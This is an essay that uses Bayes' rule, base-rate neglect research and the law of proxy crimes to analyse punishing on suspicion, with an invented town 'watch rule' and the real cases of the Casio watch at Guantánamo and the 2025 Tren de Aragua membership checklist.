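# Punishing on suspicion when the threat may not exist

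## The watch rule and the arithmetic of suspicion

A suspicion-based policy harms or burdens everyone who shows a given sign, without proof against each person. The sign is an observable feature or act that officials treat as evidence of a threat, such as a tattoo, a nervous manner or a mismatch between two income records. The consequence may be a question at an airport, a lost job or years in a camp. Governments tend to adopt such policies when they believe dangerous people are living among harmless ones and have no direct way to tell them apart.

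Whether such a policy can be justified is a question for ethics and law, but much of the answer is arithmetic. It depends on how rare the dangerous people are, how common the sign is among everyone else, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. It also depends on whether the threat exists, which officials often take for granted. A laboratory director may know that foreign spies recruit laboratory staff and be unsure only which employee is a spy, while a government that fears a hidden weapon or a coming epidemic may be unsure whether the threat exists at all.

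An invented example contains both kinds of doubt. A town council fears that a ring of saboteurs means to blow up the waterworks. Saboteurs who act together have to keep time by looking at their watches, so the council orders the police to punish everyone they see looking at a watch. No town has passed this watch rule, but a checklist for officers at US airports scored travelers for clock watching, and US authorities have treated a particular model of watch as a sign of links to al-Qaeda.

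### The town in numbers

The town has 100,000 people. The council's advisers put the chance that the ring exists at 10%, and they think it has ten members if it exists. In any hour, 90% of saboteurs would check a watch, and so would 30% of innocent people, for ordinary reasons such as catching a bus.

If the ring exists, an hour of the watch rule leads the police to punish nine of the ten saboteurs, along with 29,997 of the 99,990 innocent residents. If there is no ring, they punish 30,000 innocent people. Weighting the two possibilities at 10% and 90% gives an average of 0.9 saboteurs and almost 30,000 innocent people, or about 33,000 innocent people for each saboteur. The average of 0.9 combines a 10% chance that the police catch nine saboteurs with a 90% chance that they catch none.

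An innocent person whom the policy treats as a threat is a false positive, and a real threat whom it lets through is a false negative. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent people the police flag, here 30%. People easily confuse it with the share of flagged people who are innocent, which in the town is about 99.997%. The remaining 0.003% are real threats, and this share is called the hit rate.

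Two quantities keep the hit rate low. The base rate is the share of the whole population that is a threat, which is one in 10,000 (ten in 100,000) if the ring exists. The existence probability is the probability that there is any threat of the supposed kind, which the advisers put at one in ten. The chance that a resident picked at random is a saboteur is the product of the two, one in 100,000. Doubt about whether the ring exists therefore has the same effect on the average result as a smaller ring would.

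| Chance that the ring exists | Members, if it exists | Saboteurs punished, on average | Innocent people punished per saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 10 | 9 | 3,333 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.9 | 33,333 |
| 10% | 100 | 9 | 3,333 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.09 | 333,333 |

Even if the police were certain that the ring existed, more than 3,000 innocent people would be punished for each saboteur. Better intelligence about whether the threat is real would improve the ratio tenfold, but the police still couldn't tell a saboteur from a commuter.

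Enforcing the rule also wouldn't reveal whether the ring exists. The police should expect to see 30,006 people check a watch in an hour if there is a ring in town and 30,000 if there isn't. If residents check their watches independently of one another, the hourly total typically varies by about 145 in either direction by chance. A difference of six is too small to notice against that variation, so the council could punish people every hour for a month and learn almost nothing about whether there is a ring.

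### Bayes' rule

These figures follow from Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes. The rule says that the probability of a claim after some evidence comes in depends on how probable the claim was beforehand and on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

In counts, the rule divides the number of threats who show the sign by the number of all people who show it. For the town, this is 0.9 divided by 30,000.6, or 0.00003.

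The version in textbooks does the same with probabilities. With T for "is a threat" and S for "shows the sign":

P(T given S) = P(S given T) × P(T) ÷ [P(S given T) × P(T) + P(S given not T) × P(not T)]

With the town's numbers, the numerator is 0.9 × 0.00001 and the denominator is 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.3 × 0.99999, so the result is again 0.00003.

The odds form of Bayes' rule is the quickest to use. Odds compare the chance that something is so with the chance that it is not. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the sign appears among threats than among innocent people. Watch checking appears among 90% of saboteurs and 30% of innocent people, so its likelihood ratio is 3. The odds that a random resident is a saboteur start at 1 to 99,999, and a glance at a watch raises them to 3 to 99,999, or 1 to 33,333.

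The council's advisers are correct that watch checking is evidence of sabotage, since it triples the odds. The problems are the starting odds and a limit on how much a common sign can show. Even if every saboteur checked a watch every hour, the likelihood ratio would rise only to 100% over 30%, or 3.33. That is the maximum for any sign that 30% of innocent people show.

Several weak signs together can be stronger evidence than one, because the likelihood ratios of independent signs multiply. Starting from odds of 1 to 99,999, the police would need eleven independent signs as strong as watch checking to make it more likely than not that a resident is a saboteur. Signs are rarely independent, though. A man who is late for a train looks at his watch, walks fast, sweats and glances around him. All four signs come from his being late, so an officer who treats them as independent will overestimate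 the chance that he is a saboteur.

### Base-rate neglect

Few people reach a figure like one in 33,000 unaided. People tend to judge a case by how well the evidence fits and give little weight to how rare the thing was to begin with, which psychologists call base-rate neglect.

In the classic demonstration, reported in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1972), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had written short sketches of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. They told another 86 people that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five sketches and estimated the chance that each described an engineer. One sketch described Jack, a married man of 45 who took no interest in politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

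Both groups read the same sketch, so dividing the odds in one group by the odds in the other cancels the sketch's likelihood ratio. The result should be 70/30 divided by 30/70, or about 5.4, however strongly the sketch suggests an engineer. Someone who would give a sketch a 50% chance of describing an engineer when 30% of the people are engineers should give it about 84% when 70% are. The actual averages across the sketches were 50% and 55%.

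The participants knew what a base rate was. When the experimenters asked about a man without describing him, the median answers were 30% in one group and 70% in the other, which were exactly right. But one of the five sketches, of a well-liked and able 30-year-old called Dick, contained nothing that bore on his profession, and the median answer for him was 50% in both groups. An uninformative description was enough to make participants ignore the base rate. An officer who sees a man look at his watch has only slightly more evidence than the participants had about Dick.

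People seem to make this mistake even when they distrust the evidence. In another of the experiments, 114 graduate students of psychology read a sketch of Tom W. that a psychologist had supposedly written years earlier from personality tests. It described him as tidy, awkward and fond of science fiction. More than 95% of the students thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education. A separate group had guessed that 7% of graduate students were in computer science and 20% were in humanities or education. Yet the psychology students expected predictions from such tests to be right only 23% of the time.

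Professional experience offers limited protection against such errors. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 160 gynaecologists a problem about breast cancer screening, and 79% failed to solve it. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* cites this result alongside some forty years of similar findings among doctors. A frequent mistake is to confuse the chance that a woman with cancer will test positive with the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. In the town, the same mistake is to read "nine in ten saboteurs check their watches" as "nine in ten watch checkers are saboteurs".

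In 1995 Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed that people do much better with natural frequencies, which are plain counts such as "8 out of 10", than with percentages. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews the three decades of work that followed. It cites a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which about 4% of answers were correct with probabilities and about 24% with counts, so about three in four people still got the answer wrong when given counts.

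*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) reports a trial with 167 medical students and 162 psychology students. In the problem they were set, 10 people in 1,000 have a virus, and a test comes back positive for 8 of those 10 and for 95 of the 990 healthy people, so 8 of the 103 people with positive tests are infected. With counts, 36.2% of the students found the right answer, compared with 21.6% with odds and a likelihood ratio. The most common error with counts was to answer 8 out of 10. When the question concerned people who had tested positive twice, students did better with odds (10.6% right) than with counts (4.9%). That fits the arithmetic, since a second independent sign needs only one more multiplication in the odds form. Any official who adds up signs has to combine pieces of evidence, and about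 nine students in ten could not combine two in either form.

Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026), in *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, gave 256 laypeople medical screening problems stated in counts. Repeated exposure to the problems helped about as much as the two kinds of brief training in the study.

Researchers disagree about what these results show. Those who follow Kahneman and Tversky see the errors as evidence of a lasting weakness in human judgement. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that people handle counts well because they have always learned about the world one case at a time, and that someone who learns this way can reasonably ignore the base rate, since the counts already include it. Fenwick and colleagues point out that neither account explains everything, because mathematically trained people often succeed with percentages too. Gigerenzer and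 Hoffrage's reply also has limited application to the watch rule. A doctor who remembers 103 positive tests and 8 infections doesn't need a formula, but the town's police have never caught a saboteur, so they have no comparable series of cases to remember. The medical problems in these experiments also stated the base rate, whereas the council has only its advisers' guess.

### How sure is sure enough

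Whether to act on a suspicion depends on the harm each choice could do as well as on the probability of guilt. People carry umbrellas on days when rain is unlikely because carrying one is little trouble and getting soaked is unpleasant. The same reasoning gives an action threshold, the probability of guilt above which acting does less expected harm than not acting.

Let p be the probability that a particular person is a threat. Let F be the harm of punishing an innocent person, compared with leaving that person alone, and M the harm of missing a threat, compared with stopping it. Punishing the person carries an expected harm of (1 − p) × F. Leaving the person alone carries an expected harm of p × M. Punishment does less harm when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, and rearranging gives the condition

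p > F ÷ (F + M)

In *On Informing Jurors of Potential Sanctions*, Teitcher (2017) traces the use of this formula in criminal trials to John Kaplan, a Stanford law professor who wrote in the late 1960s. Kaplan applied it to the ratio of William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, F is 10, M is 1, and the threshold is 10/11, so a juror should convict only when more than about 91% sure of guilt.

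The ratio is open to dispute. Blackstone wrote when convicts commonly faced death, and he might not have wanted the same ratio in a case that ended in a fine. Surveys also suggest that much of the public does not share it. Teitcher cites studies in which undergraduates and people eligible for jury service favored a ratio closer to one to one, which lowers the threshold toward 50%.

The watch rule falls far short of either ratio, because a resident who checks a watch has a 0.003% chance of being a saboteur. The police would need a sign with a likelihood ratio of about a million to raise the odds from 1 in 100,000 to Blackstone's ten to one. If nine in ten saboteurs showed such a sign, fewer than one in a million innocent people could also show it.

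A defender of the rule can reply that Blackstone's ratio was made for burglars and murderers who have already done their worst, whereas a saboteur at large may poison a city. This is precautionary reasoning, which argues that a serious possible harm justifies action before there is proof of it. The formula supports it, because the threshold falls towards zero as M grows. The watch rule breaks even when missing a saboteur is 33,333 times as bad as punishing an innocent person. If the punishment is one night in the cells, innocent people serve 33,333 nights for each saboteur stopped, which is about 91 years, or roughly one long lifetime. If stopping each saboteur saved ten lives, a council that cared only about the total harm could favour the rule. If the punishment is a year in prison, innocent people serve 33,333 years for each saboteur, and stopping each one would have to save hundreds of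 lives to justify the rule.

This reply has difficulties even on its own terms. One is that checking a watch affects whom the police should punish only within a limited range of stakes. Not checking a watch lowers the odds that someone is a saboteur by a factor of seven (10% against 70%), to about 1 to 700,000. If missing a saboteur is more than 700,000 times as bad as punishing an innocent person, the formula therefore recommends punishing the whole town. If it is less than 33,333 times as bad, the formula recommends punishing nobody. A council that wants the rule has to explain why the stakes fall between those two values.

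The advisers' 10% figure also needs evidence behind it, such as an informer's report or a stolen map of the waterworks. If they arrived at it because nobody could rule the ring out, the ring is a mere possibility, meaning that no evidence favours its existence over its absence. Many other dangers are possible in the same sense. Resentment might turn one in every 3,000 wrongly punished residents to sabotage, and the rule would then produce ten saboteurs in its first hour, as many as the council feared. Nothing in the advisers' method would justify counting the danger from the ring and ignoring the danger from resentment.

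### Punishing and asking

The threshold depends on the burden as well as the threat. Suppose the police stop punishing people who look at their watches and instead ask each of them where they are going. At one minute per person, questioning the same 30,000 people takes 500 hours of innocent residents' time, or about 556 hours for each saboteur the police question. Holding the same 30,000 people in the cells for one night would take more than 80 years of their time in total.

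Many people would accept the loss of 556 hours to stop a bomber, so a sign far too weak to justify punishment may still justify a question. But if only one saboteur in ten gives himself away when questioned, stopping one takes about 5,600 hours. The rule also uses 500 hours for each hour it is in force, or 6,000 hours a day if it runs for twelve. These figures assume that the police only ask a question, which takes a minute. If they detain everyone whose answer seems odd, both the burden and the threshold rise.

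A question can also lead to much stronger evidence than the answer itself. If saboteurs give an evasive answer ten times as often as innocent people do, an evasive answer moves the odds from 1 in 33,333 to about 1 in 3,333, still far short of any threshold for punishment. Finding a detonator in someone's bag raises the odds far more, because almost no innocent person carries one.

It is uncertain whether people adjust their standards in this way without prompting. Teitcher tested a related idea, that jurors demand more certainty when the sentence will be heavier. She gave 102 mock jurors a case of either grand theft alone or grand theft with manslaughter. She then gave 297 others the same cases and told some of them the likely sentence, either two to six years or seven to twenty. The jurors understood that the punishments differed, but the certainty they required to convict did not measurably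 change.

### Proxy crimes

Criminal law already contains rules that resemble the watch rule. Legal scholars call the acts these rules punish proxy crimes. *Proxy Crimes* (Bystranowski and Mungan, 2022) defines them as conduct that is not wrongful in itself but that the state criminalises to reduce the harm from a different activity. Its standard example is the possession of burglary tools, such as a crowbar, which hurts nobody but which legislators forbid in order to catch burglars.

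The device is old, and Jeremy Bentham, who wrote of "presumed offences", listed several from the English law of his time. A mother who concealed the birth of an illegitimate child committed a felony, because the law presumed that she had killed the child or was going to. More recently, Britain, Australia and Denmark made it a crime to travel without a legitimate purpose to areas controlled by terrorist organisations, since prosecutors could rarely prove what a traveller had done there.

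Bystranowski and Mungan separate such laws from the ban on drunk driving, which also catches some people who would have driven home safely. Society has a reason to want less drunk driving because it is dangerous on average, but it has reason to want fewer people to own crowbars or check the time only as a way of targeting someone else.

A proxy crime that bans a useful preparation for the real crime makes the real crime harder to commit or less profitable, and it lets the police intervene before the harm occurs. Proxy crimes also spare prosecutors from proving an element that is hard to prove. When a law forbids officials to accept gifts, for example, nobody has to show what the giver received in return. Bystranowski and Mungan weigh these benefits against the cost of arrests and punishments and the loss when harmless people give up harmless conduct for fear of the law.

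Their model can be applied to the town. Let g be the share of the population who are potential offenders, H the harm that each does, and p the extra chance that the law lets the police prevent it. Let k be the fixed cost to a person of being put through the process, and c and b the shares of offenders and of innocent people whom the police punish. For a token penalty, too light to change anyone's behaviour, the law does more good than harm if

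p × H > k × [c + b × (1 − g) ÷ g]

In the town, g is one in 100,000, c is 0.9 and b is 0.3, so the right-hand side is about 30,000 times k. If every arrest of a saboteur prevents his attack, p is 0.9 and H must be more than about 33,333 times k, the same break-even ratio as in the action threshold. The ratio is this large almost entirely because of the term (1 − g) ÷ g, the number of innocent people for each offender.

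Heavier penalties add deterrence, which might make some proxy crimes worthwhile. Deterrence would do little here, because saboteurs could carry on by listening for the church clock, while other people without watches would miss the bus. Bystranowski and Mungan conclude that a proxy crime is less likely to be worthwhile when offenders are a small share of those who engage in the conduct, when harmless people readily give it up, and when the penalty does little to reduce the real crime. They think better of the rule that travellers must declare more than $10,000 in cash at a border. Many people carry such sums honestly, but they only have to fill in a form, which is about as much of a burden as the one-minute question.

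Burglary tools are an intermediate case, and much depends on how the statute is drafted. In *Benton v. United States*, a 1956 federal appeals case, police acting on a tip had found a sledgehammer, an axe, two wrecking bars and a knotted rope in a man's car. The statute covered any tool that might reasonably be used in any crime, unless the owner could account for it. Judge David Bazelon held it unconstitutional, reasoning that tools with many honest uses have no rational connection to a guilty purpose. He allowed that a presumption of guilt might be acceptable for things that people generally hold for illicit purposes, such as opium, so in effect he was asking for a low false-positive rate.

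The main objection to proxy crimes, whatever the totals, is that a court can convict an innocent person with everything working as intended. When a court convicts an innocent person of an ordinary crime, something has gone wrong, such as a witness lying or a laboratory mixing up its samples. Under the watch rule, the resident did look at his watch, the prosecutor proved it beyond reasonable doubt, and no appeal can show that the verdict was mistaken. The legal philosopher Michael Moore calls the use of proxy crimes "an evasion of our normal requirements of proof beyond a reasonable doubt". The public also cannot tell from the verdict what the person is supposed to have done wrong.

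The weight of the objection depends on what one thinks punishment is for. *Retributivism, Consequentialism, and the Risk of Punishing the Innocent* (Bystranowski 2017) contrasts retributivists, who hold that punishment must depend on what a person deserves, with consequentialists, who judge punishment by its results. Retributivists have strong reason to keep the standard of proof high, while consequentialists may find it desirable to relax it in some cases. A retributivist can reject the watch rule without knowing the size of the town, but a consequentialist needs the numbers. One of these, g, is less certain for the watch rule than for any law about crowbars. Everyone agrees that burglars exist, but the ring may not, so the council must multiply its g by the chance that it does.

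Bystranowski and Mungan propose a compromise, an affirmative defence that lets the accused escape conviction by showing that their conduct had nothing to do with the crime the law is really aimed at. Legislators could set how strong the evidence must be, and so decide how many innocent people to spare and how many guilty people to let go. A plumber can meet such a test with his invoices, but a resident who only wanted to know the time would have very little evidence to offer.

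## Watches and tattoos as signs of membership: Guantánamo and the 2025 removals of Venezuelans

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US analysts at the Guantánamo Bay detention camp in Cuba treated a cheap digital watch as one sign that a prisoner belonged to al-Qaeda. In 2025 US immigration officers gave Venezuelan migrants points for tattoos and clothing when deciding which of them belonged to a gang called Tren de Aragua. Al-Qaeda and the gang both exist, so the difficulty was telling their members from other people. Officials knew something about how often members showed these signs, but had little information about how often everyone else did.

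### The Casio F-91W

The Casio F-91W is a black plastic watch that went on sale in 1989 and has sold in the millions. In 2011 several news organisations published secret assessments of Guantánamo prisoners. The assessments mention the watch nearly 150 times, according to KUNC's *At Guantanamo, Big Threats Found In Small Clues*, a National Public Radio report. The journalist Alex Ritman writes in *My watch is 'the sign of al Qa'eda'* that 32 detainee reports refer to the F-91W and 20 to the A159W, a silver version. The figures are compatible if some files mention the watch several times.

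Interrogators had an 18-page guide called "The Matrix of Threat Indicators", which listed the watch among many grounds for suspicion. It also listed walkie-talkies, because analysts thought radios were scarce and that a man who carried one was therefore probably a leader. Another ground was saying that one had come to Afghanistan or Pakistan to find a wife, which analysts considered a common al-Qaeda cover story. But a cover story works because many people tell it truthfully, and KUNC points out that young Muslims with no link to al-Qaeda often did travel there to marry. The more of them there were, the weaker the story was as evidence against any one man.

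The analysts had better grounds for suspecting the watch. According to a footnote in one file, al-Qaeda gave it to graduates of its explosives training in Afghanistan, and a passage that Ritman quotes describes students learning to prepare timing devices with it. According to other footnotes, Pakistani officials had found more than 600 of the watches in a terrorist safe house in Karachi. By the mid-1990s, years before the camp opened, Ramzi Yousef, who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, and two associates had worked out how to detonate bombs with Casio watches. An analyst who knew this had reason to be curious about a man captured in Afghanistan wearing an F-91W.

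Some detainees answered the accusation directly. Abdullah Kamel al-Kandari said he was shocked to hear that al-Qaeda used the watch and would have thrown his away if he had known. He also said that all four chaplains at Guantánamo wore one. Four chaplains are a small sample, but they gave some evidence of how common the watch was among innocent people, which watches found in a safe house could not.

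### Detainee 194

The file of detainee 194, a Libyan named Muhammad al-Rimi, shows how analysts combined the watch with other evidence. Al-Rimi told investigators that the Northern Alliance, an Afghan force that fought the Taliban, had captured him and that he had entered US custody in Kandahar in 2001. A senior al-Qaeda member said instead that a raid in December 2001 had led to both their arrests. Al-Rimi's captors searched him and found eighteen $100 bills and an F-91W. The bills' serial numbers were in sequence with those of money found on many other detainees.

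These pieces of evidence differ in strength. Few people unconnected to the other prisoners would have carried bills from the same series, so the money suggests at least a common source. The value of the al-Qaeda member's account depends on how reliable he was. The watch was sold in street markets all over South Asia. The analysts recorded no specific link between al-Rimi and explosives, but they concluded that, because of the watch, he should be interrogated further about possible explosives training.

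Jim Clemente, who led the FBI's Behavioral Analysis Unit at Guantánamo, thought the items found on al-Rimi justified closer questioning but were not enough for a legal case. He taught young interrogators to ask detainees why they had the watches and to check each answer with other people. He was recommending questioning rather than punishment, and the watch was a reasonable sign for that purpose.

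At Guantánamo, however, questioning a man was hard to separate from punishing him, because he had to stay in the camp for interrogators to go on questioning him. Al-Rimi stayed until 2006, when the United States transferred him to Libya. The watch was only part of the case against him, but analysts can repeat the conclusion that a detainee "warrants further interrogation" for as long as interrogators find nothing.

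In a March 2005 statement (JURIST's *Guantanamo detainees information [US DOD]* (2005)), the Defense Department defended the intelligence from the camp as a whole. It described many of the roughly 550 prisoners as highly trained and dangerous, and said that other intelligence corroborated much of what they had told interrogators. But the advocacy group Human Rights First says in *The Flawed Guantanamo Assessment Files* that intelligence agencies and federal judges repeatedly found the assessments outdated, incorrect and unreliable.

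### A third of the men with watches

One statistic in the leaked documents seems to strongly support the analysts' use of the watch. About a third of the detainees captured with an F-91W or an A159W had "known connections to explosives", a far higher rate than the watch rule could achieve. But the statistic leaves out the detainees who had no such watch. If a third of them also had connections to explosives, the watch gave the analysts no information.

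Approximate numbers show how much depends on the missing group, the detainees without the watch. The Journal's *Leaked Guantánamo files reveal Casio watch as sign of al-Qaeda training* reports that the camp held 172 prisoners at the time of the leak and had previously held about 600 others. This example assumes that the 52 reports concern 52 different men, 17 with connections to explosives and 35 without. That leaves about 720 detainees without the watch. The table shows four possibilities for how many of them had connections to explosives.

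| Connections among the 720 without the watch | Watch owners among all detainees with connections | Watch owners among all detainees without connections | Likelihood ratio of the watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (36 men) | 17 of 53, or 32% | 35 of 719, or 4.9% | 6.6 |
| 10% (72 men) | 17 of 89, or 19% | 35 of 683, or 5.1% | 3.7 |
| 33% (240 men) | 17 of 257, or 6.6% | 35 of 515, or 6.8% | 1.0 |
| 50% (360 men) | 17 of 377, or 4.5% | 35 of 395, or 8.9% | 0.5 |

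The statistic about the watch owners is the same in every row, but the watch is fairly good evidence of a connection to explosives in the first row, useless as evidence in the third, and evidence against one in the last.

Officials could have used the full files to find out which row was closest to the truth, by counting the connections of men with and without the watch. CTC (2007), a West Point study, records that tribunals reviewed 558 detainees between July 2004 and March 2005 and that the Defense Department released unclassified summaries for 517 of them.

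That count would still have needed careful interpretation. A "known connection" could mean that a man had taken explosives training or that he had associated with someone whom analysts identified as an explosives expert. Interrogators who had read the Matrix were also likely to press watch owners harder about explosives, as analysts recommended for al-Rimi. They would then find more connections among owners even if owners and non-owners were alike. But if soldiers detained some men mainly because of their watches, the camp would contain too many innocent owners, and the watch would look like weaker evidence than it was.

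If al-Qaeda gave a watch to every student in the explosives courses and Guantánamo held many former students, more than about 52 detainees should have had one. Perhaps few detainees had taken a course, or perhaps most graduates soon lost the watch or stopped wearing it. If graduates seldom kept the watch, it was a weaker sign than the footnotes suggest.

### Millions of innocent owners

The comparison within the camp covers only men who had already been selected. A soldier deciding whom to detain needs a different comparison group, the innocent men he might meet, so it matters a great deal how common the watch is among them. Suppose that half the graduates of the explosives courses wore it. If one innocent man in 100 in the area also wore one, the likelihood ratio would be 50. If one in 20 did, it would be 10, and if one in five did, it would be 2.5. Doubling the number of innocent wearers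 halves the ratio, even if al-Qaeda's habits stay the same.

The 600 watches in Karachi aren't enough to determine the ratio. They suggest that al-Qaeda had plenty of watches, which is some evidence of how many members wore one, but that evidence may be misleading because nobody is wearing a watch that has been built into a timer. To estimate the share of innocent men who wore the watch, an analyst would have had to send someone to a bazaar to count how many men there had one on.

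Even with a likelihood ratio of 10, the probability stays low when the base rate is low. If one man in 10,000 in the area had taken an explosives course, a man with the watch would have about a one in 1,000 chance of having taken one. The starting probability is much higher for a man arrested in a bomb workshop, but it is harder to judge for most of the Guantánamo detainees. US forces had captured only 5% of them. Pakistani and Northern Alliance forces had captured 86%, at a time when the United States was offering large bounties for suspects.

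How strongly a watch suggests membership also depends on how common it is among non-members, which varies from place to place. Ritman, who owned both models, joked that they were why officials kept stopping him at airports. By then young people were wearing the F-91W as a fashion item, so it was probably an even weaker sign of membership among travellers than in Afghanistan.

### The Tren de Aragua checklist

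Tren de Aragua began as a prison gang in Venezuela and grew into a large criminal organisation involved in sex trafficking, human smuggling and drugs. On 14 March 2025 President Donald Trump issued a proclamation against it under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, a wartime law last used during the Second World War. The proclamation made gang members liable to detention and removal if they were Venezuelan citizens aged 14 or over and neither naturalised Americans nor lawful permanent residents. Officers therefore had to decide who was a member, a judgement that the removal of Japanese Americans in 1942 had not required because it was based on ancestry.

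The Justice Department's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025) told officers to fill in a form with 20 observations, each worth between two and ten points. Officers at US airports had once scored travellers for signs of nervousness in a similar way. The table lists about half of the observations.

| Observation | Points |
|---|---|
| A conviction or civil penalty under a law against activity related to the gang | 10 |
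| An admission of membership to a law enforcement officer | 10 |
| Phone calls with known members about gang business | 10 |
| Crimes committed with other members | 6 |
| Written or electronic messages with known members | 6 |
| Tattoos denoting membership or loyalty | 4 |
| Insignia, logos, drawings or dress known to indicate allegiance | 4 |
| Social media posts showing gang symbols or activity with known members | 2 |
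| A group photo with two or more known members | 2 |
| Living with known members | 2 |

Anyone with eight points or more counted as a member. If a person had six or seven points, an officer could reach the same conclusion after consulting a supervisor and government lawyers. If a person had five or fewer, the officer was not to treat them as a member for the time being. Anyone officers identified as a member had no right to a hearing, an appeal or judicial review.

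There is a reasonable case for such a form. Gangs don't issue proof of membership, so officers have to rely on signs, and a form at least makes them record those signs. Convictions and admissions can be strong evidence. A tattoo alone fell short of every threshold. If all of a person's points came from symbols and associations, the officer had to consult a supervisor and lawyers, even at eight points or more. At least one category had to involve conduct or information from the past five years, and a supervisor had to approve every decision.

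These safeguards left gaps. A tattoo and a piece of clothing together made eight points, and consultation could still end with a decision to remove the person. The consultation rule did not cover someone who had exchanged messages with a gang member and lived with him, because six of that person's eight points came from a different category. The messages could be about anything, since the wording covers people who discuss business with known members "and/or are communicating with" them. The *Alien Enemies Act Alert* (2025) from ASISTA, a group that advocates for immigrants, argues that coincidental associations could easily bring a person to eight points. The form also does not define a "known member". If officers had wrongly identified one man as a member, his cousin could get points for texting him and sharing a flat with him.

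### Which tattoos?

The form gave four points for tattoos that denote membership but did not list any. An older document gives some idea of what officers looked for. In October 2023 the Border Patrol's intelligence unit in El Paso circulated pictures of tattoos it had seen on suspects and considered signs of possible membership. They included an AK-47, a train, stars on the shoulders, and a gas mask with the words "Real Hasta la Muerte", a slogan of the Puerto Rican singer Anuel AA. Oscar Sarabia Roman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), filed the 2023 document in court with *Declaration of Oscar Sarabia Roman* (2025).

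The same document cautioned agents that clock and rose tattoos and Chicago Bulls clothing were typically part of Venezuelan culture and not a definite sign of membership. For the other designs, however, the document has the same weakness as the Casio statistic. Agents had seen shoulder stars on suspects, but the document contains no estimate of how many other young Venezuelan men have them.

Some people who have studied Tren de Aragua doubt that any tattoo identifies its members. Ronna Rísquez, a Venezuelan journalist who wrote a book about the gang, has said that Venezuelan gangs do not mark membership with tattoos. That would make them unlike MS-13, a gang that Salvadoran immigrants founded in Los Angeles and whose members have often had its name tattooed on them. If Rísquez is right, a tattoo of a train has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should earn no points on the form. Gang members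 might still favour certain designs without being required to have them, but showing this would take a comparison with other Venezuelans.

### Adding up related signs

Adding points can be a convenient way to apply Bayes' rule, because adding the logarithms of likelihood ratios is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. This works only if each point multiplies the odds of membership by the same factor and the signs are independent of one another, both among members and among non-members.

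The Justice Department did not explain what a point was worth, but the value it would need can be calculated. Suppose that one in 100 of the people whom officers score is a gang member, and that the government should remove people only when it is about 91% sure, the threshold that follows from Blackstone's ratio. The odds of membership must then rise 990-fold, from 1:99 to 10:1. For eight points to raise the odds that much, four points must multiply them by about 31 and two points by about 5.6. A tattoo worth four points would have to be about 31 times as common among members as among other Venezuelans. If 30% of members had one, fewer than 1% of the others could have one. The requirement is lower if officers score only people who are already under strong suspicion, but the form has no place to enter the starting odds.

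Officers can also overstate the evidence by treating signs that tend to occur together as independent. Suppose there are 1,000 gang members among 101,000 Venezuelan migrants, and that 40% of the members and 10% of the other migrants are fans of a particular singer. Every fan has a tattoo of the singer's slogan, wears the same style of clothing and posts pictures of both online, and nobody else does any of these things. Each sign therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4. An officer who treats the three signs as independent will multiply the odds of membership by 4 three times instead of once.

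| Signs the officer sees | Ratio the officer uses | Chance of membership the officer calculates | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tattoo | 4 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Tattoo and clothing | 16 | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| Tattoo, clothing and online posts | 64 | 39% | 3.8% |

The actual chance stays the same because the same 10,400 people, 400 of them gang members, show all three signs. After seeing the tattoo, the officer learns nothing new from the clothing and the posts, so by counting all three he has counted the man's taste in music three times.

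In reality the overlap is seldom complete. The right method is to multiply the likelihood ratio of the first sign by the ratio of the second among people who already have the first. With M for "is a member", A for the tattoo and B for the clothing:

P(A and B given M) ÷ P(A and B given not M) = [P(A given M) ÷ P(A given not M)] × [P(B given A and M) ÷ P(B given A and not M)]

Suppose 80% of tattooed members wear the clothing, and so do 60% of tattooed migrants who are not members. Once an officer has counted the tattoo, the clothing multiplies the odds of membership by 80/60, or 1.33, although its ratio is still 4 when considered alone. The ratio for the tattoo and clothing together is 5.3, a third of the 16 the officer would get by multiplying 4 by 4.

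If a ratio of 4 is worth four points, a ratio of 1.33 is worth about 0.8. The tattoo and the clothing should therefore add up to 4.8 points instead of eight, which is below the threshold for even considering the person a member.

Signs of association overlap in the same way. A man who lives with a cousin will probably also text him and go out with him. If the cousin is a known gang member, the man scores six points for the texts, two for the shared home, and two more if surveillance officers often see him closely associating with the cousin and other known members. Most of those ten points come from the cousins being close. That closeness may deserve some points, since gang members do recruit relatives, but officers should not add more for each of its ordinary consequences.

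The people who wrote the form may have seen part of the problem, because they required consultation when all the points came from symbols and associations. A supervisor who knew that the signs were related could have discounted them, but the form contained no instruction to do so.

### The men on the planes

On 15 March 2025 the US government flew 238 Venezuelans to a maximum-security prison in El Salvador. It removed 137 of them under the Alien Enemies Act and the rest under ordinary immigration law. El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, said they would stay there for at least a year. Imprisonment was far more severe than the one-minute question in the watch rule, so justifying it required a much higher probability of guilt.

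The government published no evidence against the individual men at the time. According to a *Miami Herald* article among Sarabia Roman's exhibits, officers arrested Mervin Yamarte Fernandez, 29, at the Texas restaurant where he worked, and he arrived in El Salvador the next day. His sister said he had no criminal record. The families of three men told the newspaper that their relatives did not belong to a gang, and two of the families said their relatives had never been charged with a crime in any country. Such denials are weak evidence, because the family of a real gang member might well say the same.

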